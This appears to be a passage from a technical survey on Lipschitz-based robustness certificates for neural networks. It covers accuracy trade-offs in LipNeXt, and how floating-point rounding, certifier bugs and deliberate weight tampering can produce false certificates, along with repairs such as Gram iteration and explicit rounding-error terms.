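A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself reduce accuracy. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same predictions, though its certified radii don't improve. Accuracy falls when the model is also trained to have large margins.

On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* trained the same 2-billion-parameter architecture once for a radius of 36/255 and once for a radius of 1. The first version classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and the second 41.0%. Both have a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings for the larger radius.

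The choice of loss function determines how a network uses its limited capacity for margins. Brau and colleagues describe a temperature setting that raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. Lai and colleagues use a loss that gives less reward for widening a margin that is already large, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

Classes probably do not overlap enough at these radii to make the accuracy loss unavoidable. Two images with different labels can both have a certified radius of 1 if they are at least 2 apart. At ImageNet's usual size, two photographs that differ by 0.1 in every colour value are about 39 apart, and photographs of different objects are typically farther apart than that.

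Training data matters a great deal. The figures in the next table are percentages for CIFAR-10, and the generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Generated images | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
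| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Convolutional network with BRONet's layers, 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |

When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, quadrupling its size raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. *LipNeXt* attributes this to overfitting on a small dataset, in which the network achieves large margins on the training images that do not carry over to new ones. Adding generated images to the training of the 256-million-parameter network raised its ordinary accuracy by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy at the largest radius by 11.6, which narrowed the gap between the two by about a fifth, from 41.7 points to 33.3.

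More training data has diminishing returns. A tutorial by Brau and colleagues reports that on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Training without certificates has a similar problem. The tutorial gives 74% as the best accuracy against known attacks, from a model trained on 300 million generated images with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and reaching that would take around 10³⁰ operations.

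Generated data does not help every architecture equally. It raised the certified accuracy of LipShiFT on CIFAR-10 by only two points, to 65.2%. A LiResNet with the same number of parameters, also trained on generated images, reached 78.1%. The 13-point gap must come from the architecture or the training method.

Larger networks help when there is enough data. On 400 ImageNet classes, *LipNeXt* widened its network until it had 16 times as many parameters. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, about 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, and ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Adding layers beyond 64 did not improve certified accuracy further.

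There is much less evidence for language models. The model with a bound of 10 trained on a quarter as much text as the one that reached parity, and the published comparison does not include a larger or longer-trained version of it. Its accuracy was low, but a simple construction shows that a bound of 10 allows higher accuracy.

Suppose the token embeddings have a root mean square of 1 and are nearly perpendicular, so that two different tokens are about 1.4 apart. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between prompts by the token that moves most, so any two different prompts of the same length are also about 1.4 apart. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a next token gets half of the probability if its score is 10.8 and all other scores are 0. A lookup table could therefore assign any next token to any prompt without any score changing by more than 10.8 over a distance of 1.4, a slope of 7.7.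 Each score can also be extended to all the inputs between prompts without becoming steeper.

A function with a Lipschitz bound below 10 can therefore predict the most likely next token as accurately as any model. The drop to 21.2% must come from how the network enforces its bound, by holding every weight norm to 1, or from its size and training. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that a different architecture, or a method that doesn't rely on a global bound, might do better.

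## Do the proofs hold for the program that actually runs?

The proofs do not hold exactly, because they describe functions of real numbers and a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. In the networks that researchers have tested, rounding errors were too small to overturn a certificate at a useful radius unless someone had tampered with the weights. A proof that ignores rounding can't be used to distinguish the tampered networks from the others. Repairs exist for small, fully connected networks but not yet for whole transformers. Bugs in certification software have also produced false certificates, some at large radii.

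### A small jump divided by a tiny step

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers depends on their size. The gap is about 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ just above 1 and about 7 · 10⁻¹⁵ near 6 · 10⁻⁸.

In exact arithmetic, a program that computes (x + 1) − 1 returns x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x + 1 must be rounded to a representable number, and those just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart. For x = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 · 10⁻⁸, the sum rounds down to 1 and the program returns 0. The next 32-bit input is larger by 2⁻⁴⁷, but its sum rounds up and the program returns 2⁻²³. The change in output is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times the change in input.

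The jump is harmless, because for x between 0 and 1 the output is never more than 6 · 10⁻⁸ from the exact answer. The ratio of output change to input change is huge only because the input change is even smaller than the jump. The program computes a step function, which is flat except for small jumps where the rounding switches from down to up. This function has a finite Lipschitz constant, since there are finitely many 32-bit numbers, but a certificate based on that constant would be millions of times too small.

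Finite precision also changes the formulas that programs use. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 · 10³⁸, so a softmax that computed e¹⁰⁰ directly would overflow. Standard software first subtracts the largest score from all the scores, which doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) includes this step in its definition of a floating-point transformer and treats that transformer as a different function from the "real transformer" of most theorems.

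### Ratios in the millions

Islam and colleagues measured such jumps in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved a prompt's embedding in tiny steps along a sensitive direction, using 32-bit arithmetic. After each step, they divided the change in the last hidden state by the length of the step.

| Model | Prompts | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest drift of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
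| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 8.84 million | 0.0146 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0 | 3.78 million | 0.0001 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 0.26 million | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 0 | 0.68 million | 0.0003 |

Most steps changed nothing, and a few caused a jump, as in the program for (x + 1) − 1. The last hidden state never moved far.

The Jacobian, whose largest singular value was about 615 for one prompt, describes the exact function, without rounding. It predicts the running model's behaviour only when the change to the input is large enough to outweigh rounding errors. Changes below about 10⁻¹⁰ usually left the output identical to the last bit, which Islam and colleagues call the constant regime. This threshold was roughly the same along all 4,096 singular directions, although their singular values ranged from about 615 to almost zero. In the chaotic regime, just above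 the threshold, rounding errors dominate, and directions with large and small singular values produce similar changes in the output. In the signal-dominated regime, which includes changes of 0.1, directions with large singular values affect the output most, as the Jacobian predicts. The same pattern appeared at smaller changes in 64-bit arithmetic and at larger changes in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning.

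Averaging removes much of the rounding error. Along the steepest direction, a single measurement gave a ratio above 900. When Islam and colleagues averaged over ten copies of the input with added noise of about 10⁻⁹, the ratio fell to about 600, close to the exact value.

Jumps this small can change the predicted token only when the two best tokens are almost tied. In the sweeps on Llama with TruthfulQA, the leading token's margin averaged 0.54, and the average minimum was 0.50. In the other three rows, the mean and the minimum agree to four decimal places. To see predictions flip, Islam and colleagues had to construct an embedding at which two tokens were nearly tied. On a fine grid within 10⁻⁸ of that point, about 16% of neighbouring points had different predictions. The experiment shows that rounding can decide a near tie, but it does not measure how often real prompts produce one. Islam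 and colleagues also attribute many failures of systems in which several language models work together to rounding, but they did not test any such system.

### False certificates from faulty software

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the certifier that Klas Leino and colleagues released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Tobler's team trained a classifier on MNIST's handwritten digits without any robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This hardly affects the network's Lipschitz constant.

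The certifier marked 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly and robustly classified at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

The mistake was in the rescaling step of power iteration, which the program used to calculate spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the program divided each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. When a layer's weights are tiny, the vector's length is much smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is far too short and the program underestimates the norm. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, it returned 9.43 · 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵.

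Tobler and colleagues found two other faults. The program certified at every radius any input whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. For weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the program certified every input.

### Bounding the spectral norm from above

Power iteration is unsafe for certificates even without bugs, because it approaches the spectral norm from below. Stopping it early therefore inflates the certified radius.

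Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result. Each step squares every singular value, so the largest soon becomes much larger than the others. The method then computes the final matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. Taking one square root for each step undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M.

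The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 2 and 1.9, so the correct answer is 2. Power iteration starts from an equal mixture of the two singular directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.951 | 2.759 |
| 2 | 1.961 | 2.131 |
| 5 | 1.974 | 2.001 |
| 10 | 1.989 | 2.000 |

If a network had twelve such layers and the program stopped power iteration after five steps, the product bound would be too low, which would make the certified radii about 17% too large. If the starting vector were perpendicular to the steepest direction, power iteration in exact arithmetic would stay at 1.9 however many steps it ran.

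Tobler and colleagues built a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code never certifies a prediction that is not robust. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds.

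### Rounding inside the network

The proof for this certifier still assumes that the network computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that its certificates can be false when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. For three unmodified networks, a search found pairs of inputs within a certified radius of each other that received different predictions. These radii were between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search over ordinary images found no false certificates.

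Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the output layer's rounding errors are large and remain after the cancellation. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

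Murray's repair keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and adds explicit terms for rounding. A prediction is robust at radius r if, for every rival class,

computed lead > L · r + E₀ + E_r.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead in exact arithmetic, E₀ bounds the rounding error at the original input, and E_r bounds it at every input within the radius. This check rejected every false certificate that the searches found.

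At 32 bits, the check certified 95.50% of MNIST images instead of 95.74%, but only 18.90% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 46.12%. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proved limit on its rounding error, which cut the calculation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 20 seconds. At 16 bits, the check certified nothing.

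A transformer would need a much better error term. Each layer's rounding error passes through all the later layers, so the limit on the final error contains the product of their Lipschitz bounds. Emadi's formula gave a bound of about 7 million for one attention sub-layer with its normalisation. An error of 6 · 10⁻⁸ could therefore grow to 0.4 after one sub-layer and to about 3 million after two. This method therefore gives no useful limit on rounding errors for a transformer without a useful Lipschitz bound. When every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the final error is at most the sum of the errors from each layer.

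### Training in low precision

The networks in *LipNeXt* have such layers, but they train in bfloat16, where rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Their Lipschitz bound of 1 requires orthogonal weight matrices. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by a matrix exponential, which would keep it orthogonal in exact arithmetic. To save time, the program usually computes only the first few terms of the exponential's series, and the small errors accumulate. Once per pass through the training data, a singular value decomposition resets every singular value to 1.

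This corrects the drift, but *LipNeXt* does not bound the remaining rounding errors in the weights or calculations. Small errors in the weights would matter little. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 1.001, the overall bound would be 1.03 and the radii would be about 3% too large. Errors in the calculations are harder to bound. Murray's worst-case analysis gives no useful bound in bfloat16 once a layer has 256 inputs, and LipNeXt's layers have at least 1,024. Many chips add up 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the errors smaller, but Murray's theory does not yet cover this.

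Low precision can also disrupt training. LiResNet, which estimates its Lipschitz bound by power iteration during training, occasionally overflowed in bfloat16 on ImageNet and had to use 32-bit arithmetic.

### Which repairs exist for transformers?

For transformers, researchers have applied these repairs only to individual operations. One repair is outward rounding, in which a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the exact value lies between them. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe how to do this for their softmax step, and the method passed all 361 of their test cases, but their published certificates for attention models use ordinary rounding. In one check, every certified lead was above 10⁻⁴, which makes errors less likely but doesn't prove a limit on them.

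Rounding the verifier's arithmetic outward also does not account for rounding in the network. Accounting for both can greatly reduce the share of inputs that a verifier can prove robust, even for a network without attention. Murray tested a bound-propagation verifier on a fully connected network that classifies images of clothing. The share of images both classified correctly and proved robust fell from 49.4% to 17.5% when the test included 32-bit rounding, even though it undercounted the rounding errors.

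Explicit rounding-error terms exist for parts of a transformer. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) bounds the rounding error in self-attention by following it through the scores, the softmax and the weighted average. *TAO* (2025) calculates limits on the rounding error of each operation in Qwen3-8B and BERT-large, so that people can check results computed on different devices. Both use first-order approximations, which leave out the products of small errors, and neither bounds the error over a whole region of inputs, which a certificate would require.

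The certifiers with machine-checked proofs do not cover attention. Tobler and colleagues' certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Murray's theory, also machine-checked, allows biases and some other activations, but it would need further error terms to cover residual connections.

Randomised smoothing avoids most of the problem because its theorem allows any base classifier, including a transformer with rounding errors. But the theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise and exact addition of that noise to the input, and a computer can only approximate both.
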